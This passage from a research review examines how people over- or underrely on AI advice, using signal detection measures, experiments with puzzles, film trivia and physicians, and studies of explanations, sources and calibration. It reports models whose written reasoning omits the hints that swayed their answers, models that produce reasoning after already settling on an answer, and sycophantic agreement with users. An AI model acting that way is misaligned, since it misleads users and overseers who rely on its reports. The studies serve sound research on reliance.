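where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The user who follows 85% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a d′ of 1.04 − (−0.25), or 1.29. Anyone who follows at random has a d′ of 0. A companion measure, response bias, is −½ times the sum of the two z values. It is negative for people who lean towards accepting advice and positive for people who lean towards rejecting it.

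A person's score depends on bias as well as sensitivity. The average rates that Berger and colleagues found give a d′ of about 0.43, which is better than chance, but a strong bias towards rejection (0.63) lowers the score to 68.5, below that of the user who follows advice at random 75% of the time. Under the standard model, someone with so little sensitivity should follow the advice almost every time, and would still score only just above 80.

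### The rational benchmark

Counting errors can suggest the wrong remedy. The user who follows the adviser in a random 75% of disagreements accepts 9 pieces of wrong advice and rejects 8 pieces of right advice. By that count she errs slightly more towards overreliance, so a manager might tell her to trust the adviser less, even though she would gain 5 points by always following it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed this contradiction in published experiments and proposed to measure people against an ideal decision-maker. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person takes the adviser's answer. The rational baseline is the score from always following the adviser or never following it, whichever is higher, and in the example it is 80. The rational benchmark is the expected score of someone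 who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the likelier one. If the cases contain enough evidence to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 92, so a person can add at most 12 points to the baseline.

Guo and colleagues then split a person's shortfall into two parts. They work out what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the adviser exactly as often as that person does. The gap between the benchmark and this score is reliance loss, which comes from following too often or too seldom. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from following in the wrong cases. They express both as shares of the value a person can add, but points are easier to read here:

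| What the user does in disagreements | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 32 | 0 |
| Follows in 75%, whoever is right | 1 | 16 |
| Always follows | 12 | 0 |
| Follows 85% of right advice and 40% of wrong | 0 | 9.6 |

The user who scores 82.4 follows the adviser in 32 of the 44 disagreements, as often as the ideal decision-maker does. She needs help recognising which advice to follow, and telling her to trust the adviser more or less would not provide it.

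Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the advice somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly, and most of their loss came from following it in the wrong cases. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so participants had hardly any chance to beat the model.

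Whether a user overrelies or underrelies depends heavily on what information the ideal decision-maker has. Suppose the cases contain no clue about who is right in a disagreement, but the adviser is still right in 32 of the 44 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker then always follows the adviser, and the benchmark falls to 80. A user who follows it 75% of the time now underrelies, though the same behaviour counted as slight overreliance with full information. The benchmark is the best available account of justified deference because it is based on what a person could have known when she decided.

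An ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to calculate when every case is a different text, because researchers cannot observe how often the adviser is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate a range. The upper bound assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known the correct answer to each case, which is too generous. The lower bound groups similar cases together, which discards some evidence.

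### Long texts without a first answer

Every measure based on disagreement requires knowing what the user would have answered alone. The junior lawyer had no answer of her own when she typed in the facts, and her two-page memo is not simply right or wrong. She might keep three of the four court decisions, drop the fourth and change the month. She might also have steered the model with follow-up questions, and then nobody can cleanly separate its contribution from hers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) identifies these as the main reasons why measures of agreement and switching fail for language models.

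Researchers could ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, but Schoeffer and colleagues warn that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may stick to a guess once they have made it. Berger and colleagues used a control group for studies without first answers. If 40% of people working alone disagree with the adviser's answer, but only 30% of those who see the advice do, then the advice changed the answers of about a quarter of those who would have disagreed. This method gives a rate for the group but cannot show whether any particular person was persuaded, and it still needs a single answer to compare.

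Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text users keep, by counting edits or comparing the meaning of sentences and paragraphs in the draft and the final version. This works for long documents, but it has the same weakness as the agreement fraction. A lawyer who reads all four decisions, finds the memo correct and sends it unchanged gets the same score as one who sends it unchecked. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by whether users achieve their goal. That suits advice with no agreed right answer, but the result may take weeks to appear, and a client can win despite a bad memo.

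Researchers can plant errors in a long text so that they know which statements are wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection to individual statements, counting a corrected error as a hit and a changed true statement as a false alarm. Overreliance then means being too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means being too strict. Because a text usually contains few errors, rates of 0% and 100% are common, and they make d′, the measure of how well someone tells errors from true statements, infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding one half to each count and one to each total. If a memo has one false citation and three true ones, a lawyer who corrects only the false one gets rates of 75% and 12.5%, and a d′ of only 1.8 for flawless work. Researchers therefore need several texts per person to get informative scores.

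Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a model's answers and recorded what people did on screen. Their 77 participants, mostly students, used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each attempt. The researchers had told the model to include plausible errors, 11 in the article task and 20 in the trip task, and to defend them if challenged. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar sequences, and looked for groups whose members had kept unusually many or few errors.

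In the trip task, people who overrelied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the result. People who overrelied little pasted one to three times, sometimes revised what they had pasted, and were more likely to begin by reading the task. In the ranking task, those who overrelied went back to the model's answer for each item, while the others read it once and then finished the ranking on their own.

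These traces could let software warn a user before an error reaches the final document. But the evidence is correlational and comes from short tasks under time pressure, and most of the patterns appeared in only one task. The study also gave each window the person's score for the whole task, so it cannot show that a particular burst of pasting introduced a particular error. Heavy pasting from a correct source would leave the same traces.

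Follow-up questions are an especially ambiguous sign of checking. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking them, along with clicks on sources, to see how much people verify. But in Liu and colleagues' ranking task, a small group paused for a long time, questioned the model and still accepted its wrong answer. The model had been instructed to defend its errors, so the experiment probably understates how much such questions help. Still, someone who asks the model whether its memo is right has consulted no other evidence. A log showing that the junior lawyer opened the four court decisions would be better evidence of checking, although she may not have read the right paragraph.

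## How readily do people adopt a generative model's answer?

Even with a complete log of the junior lawyer's clicks, we could not tell whether the model changed her mind or she would have settled on March anyway. Experimenters can measure a model's influence by secretly controlling whether its advice is right and comparing people who receive it with people who work alone. In two sets of experiments from 2026, people with access to a model gave many wrong answers that they would not have reached alone, and felt more confident than people without one.

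### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

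Each participant saw seven puzzles. Those with access to a model had a chat window running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short justification. Participants could consult it as often as they liked or ignore it.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no access to a model. The other 238 could chat with one, and opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the model's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. The table shows the share of puzzles that people answered correctly, including those where they never opened the chat.

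| Experiment | Without the model | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 points when the model was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong (15 in the paper's rounded summary). The fall is better evidence of deference than the 79.8% figure, because more than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. Many of those who "followed" the model to the tempting answer would have given that answer without it.

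Participants with the model were also more confident, at 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3 for those without it. Their confidence was not significantly lower when they happened to receive more wrong advice.

In the second experiment, 485 people worked either without a time limit or with 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those with the limit scored 71.3% when the model was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, so good advice more than made up for the lost time. Those without the limit scored 80.0% and 20.4%.

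In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. But the reward and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone, and wrong advice still left them about 19 points below their unaided score, compared with about 12 points for the control group. The unaided scores come from only one puzzle per person, and the effects of the money and the feedback cannot be separated because the same participants received both.

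Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", in which a person stops forming their own answer and adopts the model's. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a mental task to save effort but keeps thinking about the problem. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the model and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time, overrode it with the correct answer 19.7% of the time, and otherwise gave a different wrong answer. Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as surrender, although they did not observe how much anyone thought, so their count would include a participant who studied the model's justification carefully and found it convincing.

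### The disappearance of "I don't know"

When a junior lawyer cannot work out a deadline, telling the partner so is often the most useful thing she can do. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to a model makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

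In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication that replaced the live model with its recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on screen unasked, and the figures for people with no money at stake were 35% and 1%. The drop in declined answers therefore does not depend on people choosing to seek advice.

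When nothing was at stake, people without the model answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it only 9.2%, so some people with the model must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the model and 75.9 with it.

In three of the experiments, some participants also had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. In the first of these experiments, people with the model asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions with stakes, instead of 5.44 without, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. They still declined only 2% of the time. By a rough calculation from the averages, they lost about 38 cents over the six questions and people without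 the model lost about 8, so both groups would have done better by declining every question.

When the next experiment reminded participants of the stakes before every question, the rate of declining rose from 2% to 8% among people with the model and from 32% to 41% among those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to a model would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

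### When deferring is sensible

A person who knows that a model is usually right has good reason to prefer its answer to a hazy memory of a film. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results cannot reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That does not follow, because participants had no obvious way to tell that the questions had been chosen to make the model fail. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five. Deferring as readily to one of those models would probably have raised participants' scores.

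The puzzle experiments support the same objection. The assistant was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it in the first experiment averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for those without it. If people behaved the same way regardless of the assistant's accuracy, access would raise their average score as long as the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time.

With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, those participants would score about 69%, mainly because they didn't open the chat on nearly half of the puzzles. Someone who copied every answer would score 95%. On puzzles like these, which current models rarely miss, people would lose far more by not asking the assistant than by deferring to it, although Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarising the research for managers, concluded that the danger lay in deference.

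Good sense explains only part of this deference. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, participants with 10-cent stakes asked the model less and got more answers right than those with nothing at stake, although the stakes gave them no new information about the model. The participants with nothing at stake must therefore have had knowledge or doubts that they did not use. In the third puzzle experiment, participants learned from feedback that their assistant often made mistakes, but they still followed 58% of its wrong answers. Their confidence did not differ reliably between puzzles where the model was right and puzzles where it was wrong. These results suggest that people do not examine advice as well as they can, even when relying on it is reasonable overall.

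### Physicians who received wrong advice

Solving puzzles is a poor stand-in for professional work, because the participants had no special training and their mistakes would not harm anyone else. Trials with physicians at least test people who know enough to recognise bad advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

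Reviewers who did not know which advice each physician had received scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the scores average all six cases and the loss fell only on the three with planted errors, scores on those three dropped by about 28 points.

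This is strong evidence that trained professionals adopt wrong advice even when they are free to ignore it. But every physician in the trial had access to the model, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed advice made them perform worse than they would have alone. An adviser that is wrong in half of all cases is also far worse than any a hospital would knowingly use.

Other studies suggest that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without help. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

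Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians treat an adviser with a more ordinary error rate. They had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each. For each question, the physicians recorded an answer, saw the answer and sources from a system built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

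Physicians switched to the system's answer 64.3% of the time when they were initially wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were initially right and it was wrong. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.74, better than the 0.43 from the pooled older experiments but well short of reliable judgement. The 64.6% figure comes from only 48 decisions, and the study did not randomly assign physicians to work with or without the system. Physicians also had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which probably made them more resistant to it than a doctor who asks the model first.

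Newer models have not removed the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six recommendations. Showing a reliability rating for each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points, so physicians who did not see the ratings were missing errors they could have caught.

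### Why people accept the answer

Researchers often say that people defer to generative models because the answers are fluent. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat smooth, confident answers as authoritative and so feel less need to examine them. They did not test this by varying how the answers were written, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested the idea directly. A proper test would give people the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy prose.

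Studies of older kinds of AI show that people will defer to a wrong answer even when it comes without prose, though fluent prose may make matters worse. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A bare category on a scale misled them, just as short instructions had misled the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

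Perceived authority fits that experiment better. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct so that the supposed product would seem credible, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. They had no comparison group without the ten correct suggestions at the start, so the effect of those suggestions is unknown. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people commit a "fallacy of composition" when they see a model do well on a narrow task and infer that it is competent at others. The inference usually works when judging people, because their abilities tend to carry over from one task to the next. A lawyer who has seen a model summarise contracts perfectly may expect too much of its advice on foreign tax.

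Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, which also fits the authority explanation. But they measured trust after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the model.

People may also adopt a model's answer because it saves effort. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait called need for cognition, were less affected by the model's errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer when advice is harder to verify. People also relied on the model less when the stakes gave them a reason to make an effort.

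The idea that people defer to save effort fits less well with the results under time pressure, because it predicts that a 30-second limit would increase their use of the model. Participants with the limit opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without it, and followed wrong advice about equally often (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). In the pooled analysis, time pressure reduced successful corrections of the model by about 12 percentage points. Most of that drop came from people who rejected the advice and then failed to find the right answer, so time pressure seems to have reduced people's ability to replace bad advice more than their willingness to reject it.

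Surveys of working professionals also link reliance to reduced effort. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. According to a summary by Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) in *When AI performs, what remains?*, workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey shows an association, which could arise because people are most confident in the model on easy tasks that need little thought. It also recorded how hard people believed they had thought and didn't measure whether their work was right.

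The 119 software practitioners surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gave a more reassuring account. They described turning to models before documentation or colleagues, but said they kept verifying the output. They may well do so, but their own account does not establish it, since the pilots who "remembered" confirming cues that had never appeared would presumably also have said they had checked.

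### Models that agree with the user

People may also accept a model's answer because it agrees with what they already think. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. If the junior lawyer writes that she thinks the claim expired in January, the model may be more likely to answer that it did.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used 61 published case records to measure how eight models' diagnoses changed after they saw a clinician's reasoning. The share of simulations in which the model's and clinician's lists of possible diagnoses had at least three in common rose from 65.8% before the model saw the reasoning to 93.5% after. Some of this movement was useful because some of the reasoning came from experts, but models also moved towards deliberately misleading reasoning. When models were allowed to compute for longer before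 answering, they repeated harmful recommendations 58% to 84% less often, depending on the severity of the harm.

The two main studies of how people respond to a model that agrees with them, both reviewed by Riva and colleagues, reached conflicting results. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that language models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when the actions were questionable. In experiments on interpersonal advice, participants rated sycophantic models as more trustworthy and preferred them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants economic decision tasks and a measurably sycophantic model. The model still brought participants with opposite initial leanings closer together, and it improved accuracy on tasks with an objective answer.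 When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, participants converged less and rated it as less useful.

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because Cheng and colleagues measured trust and preference, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's main result concerns what people chose. A sycophantic model can still give people enough information to improve a decision. The two studies do disagree about whether people value the extra agreement. Someone who describes a quarrel with a friend may be looking for support, while someone choosing between investments wants to choose well, but no experiment has yet compared the two situations.

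Conlon and Schwardmann's setting is probably closer to professional advice. Their results suggest that sycophancy makes people defer less, because a model that agrees with them gives them little reason to change their minds. The danger is that the model repeats a lawyer's mistake and she takes the agreement as independent confirmation.

### When people reject the advice

Marcoccia and colleagues recall that in older research on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated "algorithm aversion", the tendency to use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks. The two findings are compatible, because someone can favour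 an algorithm at first and lose trust in it after an obvious error.

In early trials of generative models in medicine, the problem looked more like a failure to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to work with or without a language model, GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians who had the model may have rejected its advice or asked it poor questions, but either way they left most of its ability unused. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, did find that physicians diagnosed better with AI, whether they consulted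 it before or after forming their own opinion.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the model once or never, and they scored similarly to people without access. The high rates of following the model's answers come from people who had chosen to consult it. This partly explains why the results differ from those of older experiments, which often showed advice to everyone.

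Another part of the difference probably comes from whether people have already committed to an answer. The studies in which people discounted advice usually asked for a first opinion. But Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, let people consult the model before they wrote anything down, which is how most professionals use one. Neither explanation is complete, since people in the last film experiment gave up answering "I don't know" even when the advice appeared without their asking for it.

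### Who defers more

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test resisted wrong advice more in the first experiment and in the pooled data, but not in the second. People with a strong desire for definite answers followed the model more often in the first experiment, the only one that measured this trait.

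Experience partly protects professionals from accepting wrong answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but still correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms shown with a wrong suggestion.

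The people most easily misled by a model can also gain the most from its good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Novices told to trust the model less would therefore lose some of its benefit. Their trust may also grow with use. Riva and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI agents in which trust increased more among less skilled workers after they had worked with an agent. Nobody has yet tested whether that extra trust was justified.

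## Do explanations, sources and stated confidence expose errors?

Trust in a model is useful only if people trust its right answers more than its wrong ones. The junior lawyer's memo contains an argument for the March deadline, links to four court decisions, and perhaps a remark that the model is confident. Any of these could make her more willing to accept the memo, but they help her catch a mistake only if they tend to look different when the deadline is wrong.

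Suppose people follow 60% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a fluent argument raises both figures to 80%, they trust the model more but are no better at spotting its errors. If links to evidence raise the first figure to 70% and lower the second to 40%, they can partly tell right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the argument changed only their response bias, while the links raised their sensitivity (d′) from 0 to about 0.78.

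### Reasons that need not be causes

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them achieve their goal. MYCIN's rule trace was faithful, but it could omit all the medical reasons for following the rule. Generative models tend to have the opposite fault, because the reasons they give may be plausible without having led to the answer.

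An experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, shows how easily a model can produce such a case. For each of 12 factual questions with two possible answers, they asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, why the right answer was correct and why the wrong one was, and it wrote a paragraph supporting each. People later rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

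Many newer models write out their working before the visible answer. This working is a better candidate for the real cause, since the model computes its answer partly from it. Researchers usually test its faithfulness with hints:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint towards another answer, such as a remark that the user favours it.
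3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of such cases in which it does.

According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study found rates as low as 25% for some types of hint in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher overall rates of 69.7% when a language model judged the reasoning and 82.6% when a system built partly on keyword matching did. Rates also varied widely between model families, but in every family they were lower for hints that applied social pressure than for hints that invited the model to break a rule.

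The result on social pressure suggests that the model's reasoning is less likely to show when the junior lawyer's own opinion has swayed its answer.

The memo may also reveal less than the working behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that, in their working, open-weight models mentioned misleading hints that they left out of their visible answers. The working is not fully reliable either. The same paper describes 2026 research on "Reasoning Theater", which examined models' internal activity and found that some had reached an answer early but went on generating reasoning.

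The memo's reasons can still be useful. If one of them is that the limitation period runs from the date of the supplier's breach under a particular section of a statute, the lawyer can read that section. The soundness of the argument doesn't depend on what produced it. She should treat the reasons as claims to check, not as a record of how the model arrived at March.

### Explanations and links compared

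In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight questions each and showed them a prepared answer to each question. Half of the answers were right. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, which probably explains why people who saw only the answer followed wrong answers more often than right ones.

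| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct overall | Projected score if the model were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow right answers 6 points more often and wrong answers 10 points less often.

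The last column assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate model. Explanations do better in that column than in the experiment because most of the answers they encourage people to accept would be right. Differences of two or three points are too small to rank the options. But someone who accepted every answer from that model would score 90%, so sources are most valuable where wrong answers are common or have serious consequences.

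In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people respond to false output, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) suggest that sources and explanations differ because sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment (189 of 308) never opened a source, and people opened one on only 26% of the occasions when they could. When the model was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

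When the model was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. The sources were real, relevant and usually accurate. Some participants also wrote that links alone made an answer more credible. Trusting links in this way would be dangerous with a memo whose citations are invented or do not support its conclusion.

Contradictions were a clearer sign of error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Only three explanations were contradictory, and the questions may have differed in other ways.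 The 69.7% rate also suggests that most readers missed the contradiction or did not act on it.

### Evidence on the same screen

People look at evidence far more often when they don't have to leave the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. An older open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled each claim true or false, and the researchers chose the claims so that half the labels were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents from boxes on the same screen. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

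Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Sixty-four per cent of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

Warren and colleagues also varied the explanation. The group that saw reasons for the verdict followed 76.1% of right verdicts and 39.5% of wrong ones. The group that saw reasons for the model's uncertainty followed 71.4% and 32.1%, and the group that saw only the verdict and a certainty score followed 72.8% and 35.5%. These differences were not statistically significant, although the study could have missed small effects.

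People read less when they were given explanations. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. People seem to have used the explanations partly as summaries, which saves time if the summaries are accurate.

This is encouraging evidence that people can reject wrong advice when they have the material to judge it. But every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. Participants also never had to supply a better verdict, and "do more research" was an easy answer to give. For a lawyer with a filing to finish, every extra hour of research delays the work.

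The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that familiar ones would not sway people. Participants' comments showed that some looked for other signs of reliability, especially statistics, even though a document full of statistics can still be wrong.

### Calibration and what readers infer

A model could also state how likely each answer is to be right. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

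| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Errors caught by checking the 50 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 answers, 60% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | 20 of 25 |
| B | 75% on all 100 | 75 | 12 or 13 of 25, with 50 picked at random |
| C | 99% on 50 answers, 95% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | 20 of 25 |

Models A and B are perfectly calibrated, but B's figure does not help a lawyer decide which deadlines to check. Model C is badly overconfident, yet it ranks its answers as well as A does. A lawyer who knew C's record would check every answer marked 95%, but one who took the numbers literally would expect about three errors in 100 and might check nothing.

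Warren and colleagues' experiment shows that certainty scores can influence people even when the scores carry no information. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty score above 50% and 46.5% of those below it. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that verdicts with high scores were wrong as often as those with low scores. Participants could not have known this, and it was reasonable for them to expect the score to indicate accuracy.

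The scores were also hard to interpret. For one claim, the screen showed the verdict "False" with a certainty of 31%. Someone who read 31% as the chance that the verdict was right would conclude that the claim was probably true. The researchers had instead calculated the score from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probability was spread between "true" and "false".

Models usually don't state their confidence as a number, so readers infer it from the prose. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), who found a systematic gap between a model's measured confidence and people's confidence in its answers. When they changed the explanations to match the model's measured confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The model's internal probabilities therefore contained useful information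 that its usual prose did not convey.

Verbal hedges can convey some of a model's uncertainty. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced overreliance when people looked up information. But words are less exact than numbers because "probably" could mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another. Hedges also lose their value if the model attaches them to everything. The junior lawyer learns something from "I'm not sure" beside the March deadline only if the model is usually more direct when it is right.

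### How often models guess

Declining to answer is the plainest way for a model to signal doubt. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the independent model-evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering.

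Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer, but doesn't measure how often the model fails to give the right answer.

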